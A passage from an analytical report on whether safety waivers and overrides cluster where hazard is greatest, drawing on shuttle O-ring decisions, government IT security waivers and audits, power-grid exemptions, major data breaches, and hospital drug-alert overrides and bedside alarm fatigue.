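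Expert judgement also supported some of the shuttle flights. Boisjoly told the Commission that test data had given him some basis for continuing to fly in conditions within past experience. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall managers told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed a leak check, were clean and squeezed the O-rings tightly enough. None of these requirements concerned temperature, although Thiokol had tested earlier that year how well the O-ring material springs back to keep a gap closed at different temperatures. At 100°F (38°C) it stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Their managers overruled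 them, and the joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) when the shuttle took off.

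## Security waivers in software and government IT

Computer security should be a better field for testing whether waivers cluster than the Navy or the shuttle programme, because a large organisation applies the same controls to thousands of machines, some trivial and some critical. But no large register of security waivers broken down by hazard appears to be public. The nearest substitutes are a yearly count of exemptions on the power grid and government audits of overdue repairs and ageing systems.

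### From failed requirement to renewal

A waiver usually begins when a scan or inspection shows that a system fails a requirement, such as a rule to install security updates. The owner can replace the system, switch it off or ask for a waiver.

At UC Merced, a department requesting a security waiver names the rule it cannot meet, the reason, the compensating controls and an end date, and rates the sensitivity of the system's data on a four-level scale. The information security team then rates the risk, and the department head and the campus's chief information security officer must both approve. A waiver lasts at most a year, and the department gets reminders 30 days, 15 days and one day before it ends. Extending it for up to another year takes a new request and a new approval. If nobody renews the waiver, the security team closes it. Closing it doesn't fix the system, though, so a system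 that stays in use without meeting the rule is still exempt in practice but no longer appears among the active waivers.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had similar written rules. A manager could waive a control only if complying was impossible or not worth the cost, and the waiver expired after a year. But the agency's auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reported in *The Internal Revenue Service Does Not Adequately Manage Information Technology Security* (2014) that the waiver register was a spreadsheet of about ten columns, with no cost estimates or technical explanations. The register left out smaller systems and those still in development. When the auditors asked managers to justify recent moderate- and high-risk waivers, only one supplied any costs or technical reasons.

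On one IRS platform, a manager had waived 27 controls. The platform lacked secure communications and could not identify each user or detect unauthorised changes. Waivers on the same system can undermine one another, because organisations usually make up for a missing control with another control. For example, close monitoring of changes can partly make up for weak user identification, but not if that monitoring is also missing. After the audit, the IRS agreed to keep fuller records.

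### Exemptions on the power grid

The closest thing to a public waiver register covers the North American power grid. An operator whose equipment cannot meet certain cybersecurity rules can ask a regional body for an exception, but must provide compensating controls. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the rules, publishes the totals. Its *2024 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024) lists 329 exceptions in force at 94 operators, covering 11,051 devices.

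Operators justified 294 of the 329 exceptions (89%) as "not technically possible" and only three as too expensive for the benefit. Cost was probably a reason for many more, because "not technically possible" often means not possible on the equipment the operator already owns. The regulator created these exceptions in 2008 so that operators would not have to scrap long-lived equipment early. In the year to June 2024, 44 exceptions ended, most because the operator had installed new equipment that could comply.

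The register cannot show whether exceptions cluster by hazard, because only systems with a high or medium impact on the grid were eligible. Every exception therefore falls on important equipment, which is one of the counting errors described earlier. Comparing high-impact with medium-impact systems would be a fair test, but NERC does not separate the two.

The number of exceptions is also a poor guide to how much they cover. In the Texas region, five of the 29 exceptions account for 84% of the exempt devices. Few exceptions have an end date. At most four of the 329 were due to expire, and at the 2024 rate all 329 would take about seven and a half years to turn over.

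The refusals suggest that the approval process did little to screen for danger. The regional bodies approved 78 new or amended exceptions during the year and refused seven, none of them because the risk was too high. Three requests had the wrong number of devices, two covered devices that needed no exception, one went to the wrong regional body and one was refused by accident. Operators may have asked only for sound exceptions, or the reviewers may have checked paperwork more closely than risk. NERC reports that the substitute measures give comparable security and that the exceptions have not harmed the grid's reliability. That conclusion comes from a task force of NERC and the regional bodies that grant the exceptions.

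This approval process is about to disappear. In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, approved rules that let operators decide for themselves that a system cannot comply. NERC expected no great rise in exemptions, but the new wording also allows them under six requirements that had no exemption before. FERC was concerned that regulators would learn about most exemptions only through audits. It ordered NERC to set clear criteria, to require operators to report each exemption, and to send FERC yearly totals. NERC must break the totals down by region and requirement and describe the equipment and compensating controls, but it need not break them down by hazard. The first report is not due until about 2029.

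### Overdue repairs at the tax agency

When a US federal agency finds a security weakness, it must write a repair plan, known as a plan of action and milestones. The system normally keeps running with the weakness until the repair is complete, so an overdue plan has much the same effect as an exemption, even though it is not a waiver.

The IRS had created 12,089 plans to fix security weaknesses since 2005, according to TIGTA's *Security Weaknesses Are Not Timely Resolved and Effectively Managed* (2023). Of these, 2,555 were still open in August 2022. More than 500 were late, but only 23 of those, a little under 5%, concerned weaknesses rated critical or high. This small share doesn't show that serious weaknesses were less likely to be late, because TIGTA did not publish how many plans of each severity were open. The IRS was repairing critical and high weaknesses more promptly than the rest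 if they made up 10% of all open plans, but more slowly if they made up 2%.

Lateness varied a great deal between parts of the agency:

| Part of the IRS | Active plans | Late plans | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics | 160 | 140 | 88% |
| Taxpayer Advocate Service | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Criminal Investigation | 128 | 73 | 57% |
| General Support System-34 | 135 | 40 | 30% |

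TIGTA attributed much of this to staffing and management. The units with the highest share of late plans had no procedure of their own for handling them, and the research unit had the equivalent of one and a half employees working on the technical problems. The central team that oversees the plans had shrunk from 16 people in 2016 to eight. After its first interview with the auditors, the research unit sent in evidence to close 25 plans, so some plans counted as late may already have been finished but not reported.

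A second audit comes closer to direct evidence of clustering. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Federal agencies must fix each flaw by a deadline, or isolate the affected machine or remove it from the network. TIGTA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities That Remain Unremediated* (2023) describes how the IRS treated two groups of machines differently.

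The IRS's procedure was to disconnect machines that were not mission-critical. The Treasury Department twice asked it to take machines off the network, 1,001 in all, and the IRS isolated 974 of them within four business days. If a machine was mission-critical, for example because the agency needed it during the tax filing season, the IRS left it connected and either wrote a repair plan or formally accepted the risk. CISA said that neither option complied with its directive, so the IRS was in effect granting itself waivers from another agency's rule.

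This policy directs exemptions towards the most important machines, where a successful attack would probably do the most damage. There was a serious reason for it, since disconnecting those machines could stop people filing their tax returns. This fits the earlier model, in which complying becomes more burdensome as hazard rises. But TIGTA did not report how many mission-critical machines were left connected, so nobody can calculate their exemption rate or say how many of the exemptions were justified.

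Managers sometimes left less important machines connected too. In some cases they argued that a machine had to stay online to receive the upgrade that would fix it, so isolating it would prolong the danger.

The counts of overdue flaws are also unreliable. Between September and December 2022, the monthly number ranged from 494 to 5,976. When a scanner's pattern for recognising a flaw changes, a machine that the IRS has already repaired can appear unrepaired again. IRS staff estimated that such changes affected 75% of the flaws.

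Later audits suggest that the wider problems persisted. TIGTA titled one of them *The IRS's Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). In another audit that month, TIGTA (2025) told the IRS to write a repair plan for every overdue configuration flaw on one platform. The auditors also found live machines on that platform that were missing from the inventory, so the IRS could not have calculated a reliable exemption rate for it.

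### Systems too old to check

An old system can be exempt from a control without anyone requesting a waiver. In 2023 the UK government introduced GovAssure, a scheme in which departments assess their critical computer systems and independent reviewers verify the results. The Cabinet Office excluded "legacy" systems (outdated ones still in use) from the scheme because many of the recommended controls could not be applied to them. According to the UK National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), such systems are often more vulnerable to attack, since many no longer receive updates and few people know how to maintain them.

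Departments reported at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. They rated 63 of them (28%) red, meaning that serious problems were likely and would be damaging. They had no fully funded plan to fix the weaknesses in 120 (53%). This is good evidence that older systems tend to lack protection, but it doesn't show that the most dangerous of these legacy systems waited longest for money. The published totals could be the same whether all 63 red-rated systems lacked a fully funded plan or none did.

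Old systems can't be fairly compared with new ones. In GovAssure's first year, 35 departments assessed 72 critical systems, and reviewers checked 58 of them and found large gaps in basic controls. The only ratings of legacy systems are brief ones by the departments themselves, which mixed security with other problems. The National Audit Office found that when the government relied on self-assessment for security generally, it had a poor understanding of how well protected departments were.

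The United States has made slow progress on replacing its old systems. In 2019 the GAO identified ten critical ones most in need of modernisation. By February 2025 agencies had finished three. They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no date for the last. Agencies typically spend about 80% of their technology budgets on operating and maintaining existing systems, which limits the money for replacements.

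A newer GAO list contains 11 systems between 23 and 60 years old. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that seven of them run with known security vulnerabilities and four have hardware or software that the supplier no longer supports. The GAO picked these systems because they were in the worst condition, so they don't represent government systems in general. But they show that a system can be very old, essential and poorly protected at once, which makes it hard to tell which of these traits leads to the exemptions.

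### Silenced warnings, bypassed blocks and surveys

Programmers routinely grant themselves small exemptions by silencing warnings from static-analysis tools, which check a program's code for likely mistakes without running it. A programmer can silence one warning with a note in the code, or a whole group by changing the tool's settings. *Quieting the Static* (2023) covers suppressed warnings from two such tools for Java. Programmers could suppress almost any kind of warning, but in a typical project they did so for only a small portion of the kinds of bug that the tools look for.

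Suppressions are therefore concentrated in certain types of bug, but these are not necessarily the most hazardous. Developers may suppress many warnings about a type of bug because it is harmless or because it is tedious to fix. Some of the warnings came from test code and needed no action. To test whether suppressions cluster where risk is highest, researchers would also have to rate the harm each bug could do.

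GitHub's block on uploading passwords and other secrets could provide better data. A developer who overrides it has to choose a reason: the secret is a false alarm, it is only for tests, or the developer will fix the problem later. A developer admits to exposing a working secret only by choosing the last reason. An organisation could compare how often developers override the block for test account keys and for payment system keys. No such figures seem to be public.

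Surveys cover more organisations but contain even less detail. In 2026 Replica Cyber, which sells a secure platform for running applications, commissioned a survey of 200 US cybersecurity leaders. Barracuda's *Security exceptions are increasing cybersecurity risk, survey finds* reports that every respondent's organisation had granted exceptions in the past year. 63% described them as formal, and 36% said they came through informal workarounds. The 36% is the most useful figure, because informal exceptions are unlikely to appear in any register. Instead of granting an exception, an organisation can delay or cancel a project it cannot carry out securely, and 39% said theirs had done so. Replica Cyber benefits from concern about exceptions, and the survey did not measure hazard.

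### Three breaches with a missing control

Official breach reports can explain why a control was missing, but not how common that cause is, because investigators seldom write about systems that nobody attacked. The British Library, Change Healthcare and Equifax all lacked a basic protection, but for different reasons.

The British Library's review of the ransomware attack it suffered in October 2023, published in March 2024, traced the first detected intrusion to a server that outside partners and IT administrators used to log in remotely. The server did not require multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, to a password. The Library had introduced this control for its cloud services in 2020 but deliberately left out its on-site servers until it could renew its infrastructure, citing practicality, cost and the effect on other projects.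 This exclusion was a waiver, as this report uses the term, for old systems that were expensive to change. The attack had directly cost the Library £600,000 by March 2024, and the National Audit Office concluded that under-investment in technology and security had made it more severe.

Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States, also lacked multi-factor authentication on a remote-access portal. In February 2024 attackers logged in with stolen credentials, and nine days later they launched ransomware. The breach exposed the data of about 190 million people. Andrew Witty, chief executive of the parent company UnitedHealth, told Congress that company policy required multi-factor authentication on systems reachable from the internet, and that the company was investigating why this server lacked it. UnitedHealth had bought Change Healthcare in 2022 and was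 still upgrading its older technology. By Witty's account, the gap came from this unfinished upgrade rather than a waiver, but his explanation doesn't rule out that a manager had agreed to the delay.

The 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax, which affected more than 145 million people, resulted from an oversight. In March of that year, the US government warned of a serious flaw in widely used web software, for which a fix was available. Equifax passed the warning on to its staff, but its mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have installed the fix never received the warning, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Data Protection* (2018). A scan the following week failed to find the flaw on the website where customers disputed errors in their credit records. The attackers then went unnoticed for more than two months, partly because a device meant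 to inspect encrypted traffic had stopped doing so when its digital certificate expired.

A waiver register would have helped in only one of the three cases. The British Library could have listed its on-site servers as exempt and reconsidered the exemption when outside partners began to rely on them more. Equifax believed its patching rule covered the website, so it had no exemption to record. Counting all three cases as risky waivers would overstate the evidence for clustering.

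### Hazard, age or cost of repair

Security teams fix the most dangerous flaws sooner than others. Bitsight, a company that scans organisations' internet-facing systems, reported in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that the median time to fix a flaw in CISA's catalogue was 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. This is the right order of priority, but half a year is still a long time to leave open a flaw that attackers are using.

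This is consistent with the IRS evidence, because a flaw's severity is separate from the importance of the machine it affects, and expected loss depends on both. A team can fix severe flaws first on ordinary office computers and still leave the same flaws on a central server that it cannot take offline. Bitsight's comparison ranks flaws, so it could not show whether unfixed flaws cluster on critical machines. An organisation could check this by comparing how long the same flaw stays open on machines of differing importance.

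The data on repair costs are stronger. TIGTA published the number of repair plans the IRS created between January 2018 and August 2022, their estimated total cost of $905 million, and the cost of the plans the IRS had finished. Subtracting the cost of the finished plans from the total gives a rough cost for the unfinished ones.

| Repair plans | Number | Estimated cost | Average per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
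| Finished | 3,139 | $134.5 million | about $43,000 |
| Unfinished | 1,231 | about $770 million | about $626,000 |

The unfinished repairs were on average about fifteen times as expensive as the finished ones. A few very large projects could account for much of the gap, and the total may include some cancelled plans. The IRS also never replaced its estimates with actual costs when it finished a repair. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the agency completed cheaper repairs first. Severe weaknesses may cost more to fix, which could explain part of the gap, but the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) did not publish costs by severity.

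Age matters partly because older systems take more work to fix. In her column for Dark Reading, Nather imagines a security chief explaining why an account's password has not changed in two years. Changing it would take six weeks of work, because old machines and applications essential to the business depend on that account. The system is old, important and hard to fix, and if a register recorded only one of these traits, that trait would seem to explain the exemption.

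Current evidence most clearly shows security exemptions clustering around systems that are expensive to repair, many of which are old. Exemptions seem unlikely to cluster around the most severe flaws, since teams tend to fix those sooner. They could plausibly cluster around the most important systems, and the IRS followed a policy that would have this effect, but no published count confirms it. The decisive test would compare systems of similar age and repair cost but different hazard. If the more hazardous ones still had more waivers, cost could not be the whole explanation.

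## Overridden drug alerts and silenced alarms in hospitals

Hospitals keep better records of exemptions than IT departments do. Prescribing software logs each warning and the doctor's response, so researchers can count how many alerts doctors could have overridden and how many they did. They can also judge from the patient's notes whether the doctor was right. On the whole, staff seem to override or ignore fewer warnings when the patient is in greater danger, but they still pass over many important ones.

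### From prescription to override

When a doctor picks a drug, a dose and a route on the screen, the software applies a set of rules to the order. Kidney rules are a good example. Damaged kidneys clear some drugs too slowly, so a normal dose can build up to a harmful level. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied the kidney alerts at 36 primary care practices linked to two Boston teaching hospitals. The software there estimated each patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys clean the blood, with a standard formula. For a man, it is:

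clearance (ml per minute) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dl)

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. If a patient's creatinine clearance was below 50, the software changed the doses it offered and, for some drugs, suggested a substitute. For example, a doctor who prescribed the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide to a patient with a clearance below 30 would see furosemide listed as an alternative.

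Thresholds like these produce many borderline warnings. An 80-year-old man who weighs 60 kg has a clearance of about 31 if his creatinine is 1.6, and about 29 if it is 1.7. The second result triggers the hydrochlorothiazide warning, though his kidneys may be no worse than a month before. In most of the overrides that Cho and colleagues considered justified, the patient had a temporary dip or a borderline value like this one.

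A doctor who sees a drug alert can cancel the order, change it or go ahead. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two hospitals in Riyadh where no alert blocked an order outright. A doctor who went ahead had to choose a reason from a menu and could then type an explanation. Between June 2015 and December 2017, the system issued 4.45 million alerts, and staff overrode 95.2% of them.

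The recorded reasons explained almost nothing about why doctors overrode alerts. In 38% of overrides the doctor chose the menu option for giving no reason, and in another 43% the doctor chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. Of the 13,461 typed explanations, about two-thirds were meaningless, such as a row of Cs. An override took only a few clicks, so the effort of asking in the earlier request model was close to zero and screened out almost no requests.

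### Why the published rates vary so much

In the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the average rate at which doctors overrode alerts ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that were justified also differed between studies, and both measures varied widely even within a single type of alert.

| Subject of the alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
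|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drugs that are risky in old age | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The true range for kidney alerts is even wider, because the review's own table of studies includes one in which only 12% of overrides were appropriate.

A surprising amount of this spread comes from one hospital, Brigham and Women's in Boston, whose intensive care units account for both ends of the kidney range for appropriateness. The hospital had spent years tailoring the alerts in its home-grown record system, then replaced it with a commercial one in 2015. Under the old system, doctors overrode 74.4% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 27% of those overrides appropriate. Under the new one, doctors overrode 97.1%, and reviewers judged 87.5% of those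 overrides appropriate.

The doctors' judgment is unlikely to have improved threefold. About half of the overridden kidney alerts in the new system concerned potassium and similar salts. The researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant, and the old system did not have them. The number of alerts of all kinds had also risen about fivefold. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, also found far more alerts and overrides under the commercial system. They checked 43 cases in which doctors had overridden a warning never to combine two drugs, and found no harm.

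The choice of drugs matters as much as the choice of software. Adrian Wong led two intensive-care studies covering overlapping months in 2016 and 2017. Reviewers approved of 43.9% of dose overrides in the first and 88.8% in the second. In the first, three-quarters of the reviewed dose overrides were for benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives. The second, *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018), covered alerts for exceeding a maximum dose. Insulin accounted for the most overrides in that study, according to PSNet's entry of the same name.

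A little arithmetic explains why the quality of the alerts has so much influence. Let q be the share of alerts that are relevant, meaning that the doctor ought to change the order. Let m be the share of relevant alerts that doctors override anyway. Suppose that they override every irrelevant alert. Then:

override rate = (1 − q) + q·m

share of overrides that are appropriate = (1 − q) ÷ override rate

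In the table below, m is 30% throughout, so doctors are equally careful in every row.

| Relevant alerts, q | Override rate | Overrides that are appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.5% | 98% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 65% | 77% | 15 |
| 90% | 37% | 27% | 27 |

Better alerts lower the override rate, but they also lower the share of overrides that are appropriate, because few irrelevant alerts remain for doctors to dismiss correctly. The Boston alerts about drugs for older patients fit this pattern. Under the commercial system, doctors overrode only 2.3% of them, and reviewers judged just 14.3% of the small number of overrides they examined to be appropriate. A hospital that judged its doctors only by the share of appropriate overrides would worry about one of its best alerts.

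Sampling widens the ranges further. The review's lowest overall share of appropriate overrides, 29.4%, is Cho and colleagues' figure for kidney alerts. It is based on 289 overrides by 35 prescribers, who had each received more than 20 of these alerts in three years. At the opposite extreme, Park and colleagues found only 7.3% of alerts relevant in a sample drawn from drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

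Their results also show that accepting an alert is not always safe. Doctors correctly followed 13 relevant alerts, but in eight other cases they wrongly changed an order because of an irrelevant one. Doctors' first reactions also did not indicate whether an alert was relevant. Of the alerts logged as overridden, 7.0% were relevant, compared with 7.7% of those that doctors appeared to accept.

### Overrides and the danger to the patient

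The best direct test of clustering is still Yoo and colleagues' study, which found that doctors in Seoul overrode a smaller share of alerts for sicker patients. Other results from the same department fit this pattern. Doctors overrode 51.9% of allergy alerts but 65.3% of dose alerts, and the highest override rate for any presenting complaint, 86.4%, was for patients who had come in with cuts.

Even if clinicians override alerts less often when the hazard is greater, a larger share of those overrides could be mistakes. The Riyadh data allow a rough check because Alsaidan and colleagues had two pharmacists review a random sample of overrides of each type. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

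| Alert type | Share overridden | Reviewed overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts | Share of relevant alerts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose range | 97.8% | 32 of 36 | 11 | 83% |
| Duplicate drug | 94.7% | 32 of 37 | 13 | 71% |
| Drug interaction | 97.3% | 31 of 37 | 16 | 85% |
| Drug allergy | 91.3% | 23 of 37 | 35 | 80% |
| New drug allergy | 49.3% | 16 of 37 | 28 | 36% |

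Allergic reactions range from hives to fatal shock, and the two allergy alerts had the most wrong overrides per 100 alerts. This isn't clustering, because they had more wrong overrides only because more of them were relevant, not because doctors took them less seriously. The last column shows the share of relevant alerts that doctors overrode, assuming that every alert they accepted was relevant. For drug allergies, 8.7 accepted alerts plus 34.5 wrongly overridden ones makes 43.2 relevant alerts in every 100, of which doctors overrode 80%. That is about the same share as for doses and interactions, and the share for new allergies is much lower.

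Each row has only about 37 reviewed cases, so the percentages are imprecise. If some of the accepted alerts were irrelevant, the figures in the last column should be higher. Alert type is also a rough measure of hazard, since a duplicate prescription for a blood thinner can be more dangerous than a mild allergy. Even so, the calculation suggests that doctors in Riyadh missed most of the relevant warnings in four of the five categories, whether or not the stakes were high.

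Some patients come to harm after inappropriate overrides. In the most detailed of the Boston intensive-care studies, two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 overrides from six units and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' judgments, then looked for injuries among the patients who had received the drug. They found possible or definite harm after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

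Those two rates imply that roughly three-quarters of the 56 injuries followed overrides that the pharmacists had approved, because there were many more of them. An override can be a reasonable decision and still be followed by an injury. The evidence that the drugs caused the injuries is weak. In 52 of the 56 cases the reviewers considered harm from the drug only possible, and they counted an abnormal heart tracing as an injury even if the patient felt nothing. An earlier study of more than 47,000 overrides, summarised in PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), identified only seven injuries, though these too were more likely after mistaken overrides.

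The Boston team also analyzed warnings about life-threatening allergies separately. Reviewers approved of about 70% of the overrides of these warnings, compared with more than 80% when the ordered drug matched a less severe recorded allergy. There were only 29 life-threatening cases, and some were less dangerous than labeled. Ten of the 29 were for paracetamol, given to patients whose recorded allergy was to a pill combining paracetamol with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone. The other drug may have caused the original reaction.

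*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reported a much larger comparison by severity in 2026, from a specialist hospital whose software sorted problem prescriptions into three levels. The software stopped 96.9% of those at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. The difference doesn't reflect doctors' judgement alone, because a mandatory alert is also harder to get past than a reminder. Reminders achieved little, as staff let through more than 51,000 of the 52,146 prescriptions at that level.

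### Alarms at the bedside

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Staff can silence the alarm, sometimes from a central desk without looking at the patient. They can also disable it permanently, which exempts every later reading. More often, they respond slowly.

The number of alarms helps explain why staff silence them. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms against the recordings and found that 88.8% were false. A patient brushing their teeth, for example, can set off an alarm for a stopped heart.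 Even true alarms often need no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

Ignoring a minor alarm can also leave a major one switched off. When electrical interference from a loose sensor or a moving patient lasts long enough, these monitors stop checking the heart rhythm, even for lethal disturbances, and sound a technical alarm. If nobody responds, the patient is unintentionally left without that protection, and to staff in the corridor the alarm seems like another nuisance.

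Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, studied whether nuisance alarms slow nurses down. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, and classed an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have done. Only 12.9% of the alarms for a clinical condition were actionable in intensive care, and 1% on the general ward. They then estimated how long nurses outside the room took to respond to a potentially critical alarm, depending on how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

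| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These are estimates from a statistical model, and the raw response times show a less consistent pattern. After 80 or more recent alarms, nurses reached half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than when there had been few. But a quarter took them nearly an hour or longer. The nurses left some alarms unanswered for a very long time rather than responding more slowly to all of them, perhaps because they already knew why that child's monitor kept sounding. The study was also too small to adjust for how ill the children were or how busy the nurses were.

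A larger study by the same team did adjust for such things, and the effect vanished. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the researchers filmed 100 children and 38 nurses and recorded 11,745 alarms, of which just 50 were actionable. The number of recent non-actionable alarms made no difference to how fast nurses came. The type of alarm made a very large difference. Nurses typically responded to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes and to others in 10.4. For the actionable alarms, the average was under a minute, according to the Children’s Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

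This second study deserves more weight, at least for general wards. It did not include intensive care, where the first study had also found a delay. Most of the slow responses in the second study were to alarms that did not matter, which is close to the opposite of clustering.

Data from Swedish emergency departments support that reading. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three departments over two months. About 85% were technical alarms, such as those for a detached sensor. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe clinical alarms and 132 seconds to confirm the less severe ones. Staff responded more slowly to both in busy hours. The researchers estimated that an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the response to a severe alarm and about 21 seconds to a less severe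 one.

Confirming an alarm only means pressing a button on the monitor, so these times do not measure how quickly anyone treated the patient. The monitors also silence a less severe alarm if the reading returns to normal, while a severe one continues until someone comes. But nurses interviewed for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) described the same priorities, and said they went to the emergency patients first when they were short-staffed.

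Such priorities fail when a seemingly stable patient suddenly deteriorates. A nurse quoted in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) recalled that a colleague had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure collapsed. Someone had silenced the blood pressure alarm, so the team noticed late. The patient survived but recovered poorly.

It is hard to tell how common such cases are. *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026) reports a survey of 92 nursing staff in São Paulo. Seventeen had experienced an alarm-related adverse event, and 69 said frequent false alarms reduced their attention or response. The survey did not establish how many of those events involved a silenced or ignored alarm.

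### Infusion pumps and drug cabinets

Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, and many hold a library of dose limits for each drug. A nurse can confirm a dose beyond a soft limit but not one beyond a hard limit. On many pumps, the nurse can also skip the library and enter only a rate and a volume. The pump then has no drug limits to apply, so it gives no warning and logs no override. A hospital that counts overridden limits will miss these infusions, just as scanner records omitted most of the barcode workarounds in the Dutch hospitals.

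Drug cabinets are locked, computerised cupboards on the ward. A nurse can usually take out a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the order and the drug appears on the patient's list. Because this takes time, the cabinet has an emergency override that releases certain drugs immediately and records who took them for later review. This is a form of break-glass access.

A dispensing cabinet's log doesn't reliably show who took a drug when nurses use each other's logins. Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2020), in *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets*, surveyed nurses in a Finnish hospital. In the operating unit, 49 of 52 said that nurses took drugs every day while someone else was logged in. In intensive care, 14 of 29 said so. Nearly all recorded the removal, so the hospital knew which drugs had left the cabinet but often not who had taken them. More nurses reported the practice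 in the operating unit, perhaps because staff there often need drugs within seconds, but the survey did not test that.

In December 2017 an override on a drug cabinet contributed to a death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. A doctor had prescribed midazolam, a sedative, to help a 75-year-old patient through a scan. The nurse typed the first letters of its brand name, Versed, but found nothing because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name. The nurse then switched to the override, typed the letters again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. The vial's cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. Nobody monitored the patient after the injection, and she died the next day.

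A jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, and the judge imposed probation. The nurse had told the state nursing board that hospital staff used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluids. If so, an override no longer indicated that something unusual was happening.

Cabinet overrides are bound to cluster around dangerous drugs to some extent, because hospitals have to make some of these drugs available at short notice. For example, doctors need paralysing drugs quickly when they have to put a breathing tube into a patient who is failing to breathe. But the Vanderbilt case was not an emergency. The nurse needed one sedative, and the override also gave access to unrelated and far more hazardous drugs. The patient's death is a single case, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

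### More alerts, worse alerts, time pressure or sound judgement

A high override rate can mean that doctors get too many alerts, get poor ones, have no time to read them, or are right to proceed. For this reason, a 2026 review, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, warns against equating overrides with fatigue. In the earlier formula, poor alerts lower q, the share of alerts that are relevant. Fatigue and time pressure raise m, the share of relevant alerts that doctors override. Doctors with perfect judgement would override every irrelevant alert and no relevant ones, so m would be zero.

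Fatigue is an unlikely explanation for the overrides of kidney alerts that Cho and colleagues studied, because the average prescriber in the network saw only about three medication alerts of any kind a month. Prescribers who received more kidney alerts did override a larger share of them, as one would expect from fatigue. Over three years, the 544 prescribers who received 20 or fewer overrode about 70%, while the 40 who received more than 20 overrode 90.5%.

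A more likely explanation is that overrides produce more alerts. If a doctor overrides a warning and keeps the patient on the drug, the next renewal sets off the same warning. About 80% of the overrides that the researchers compared by prescription type were for renewals. So a doctor who disagrees with the rule will have more alerts and more overrides without being any more tired.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how fast they break the drugs down. Each additional alert made an override more likely, but many of the repeats were for patients who had already taken the drug without trouble, which is a sensible reason to continue. In Riyadh, the volume of alerts did not predict overrides. Inpatient orders triggered about 324 alerts per 100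 drug orders and outpatient orders about 39, yet staff overrode a slightly smaller share of the inpatient alerts (93.6% against 97.8%).

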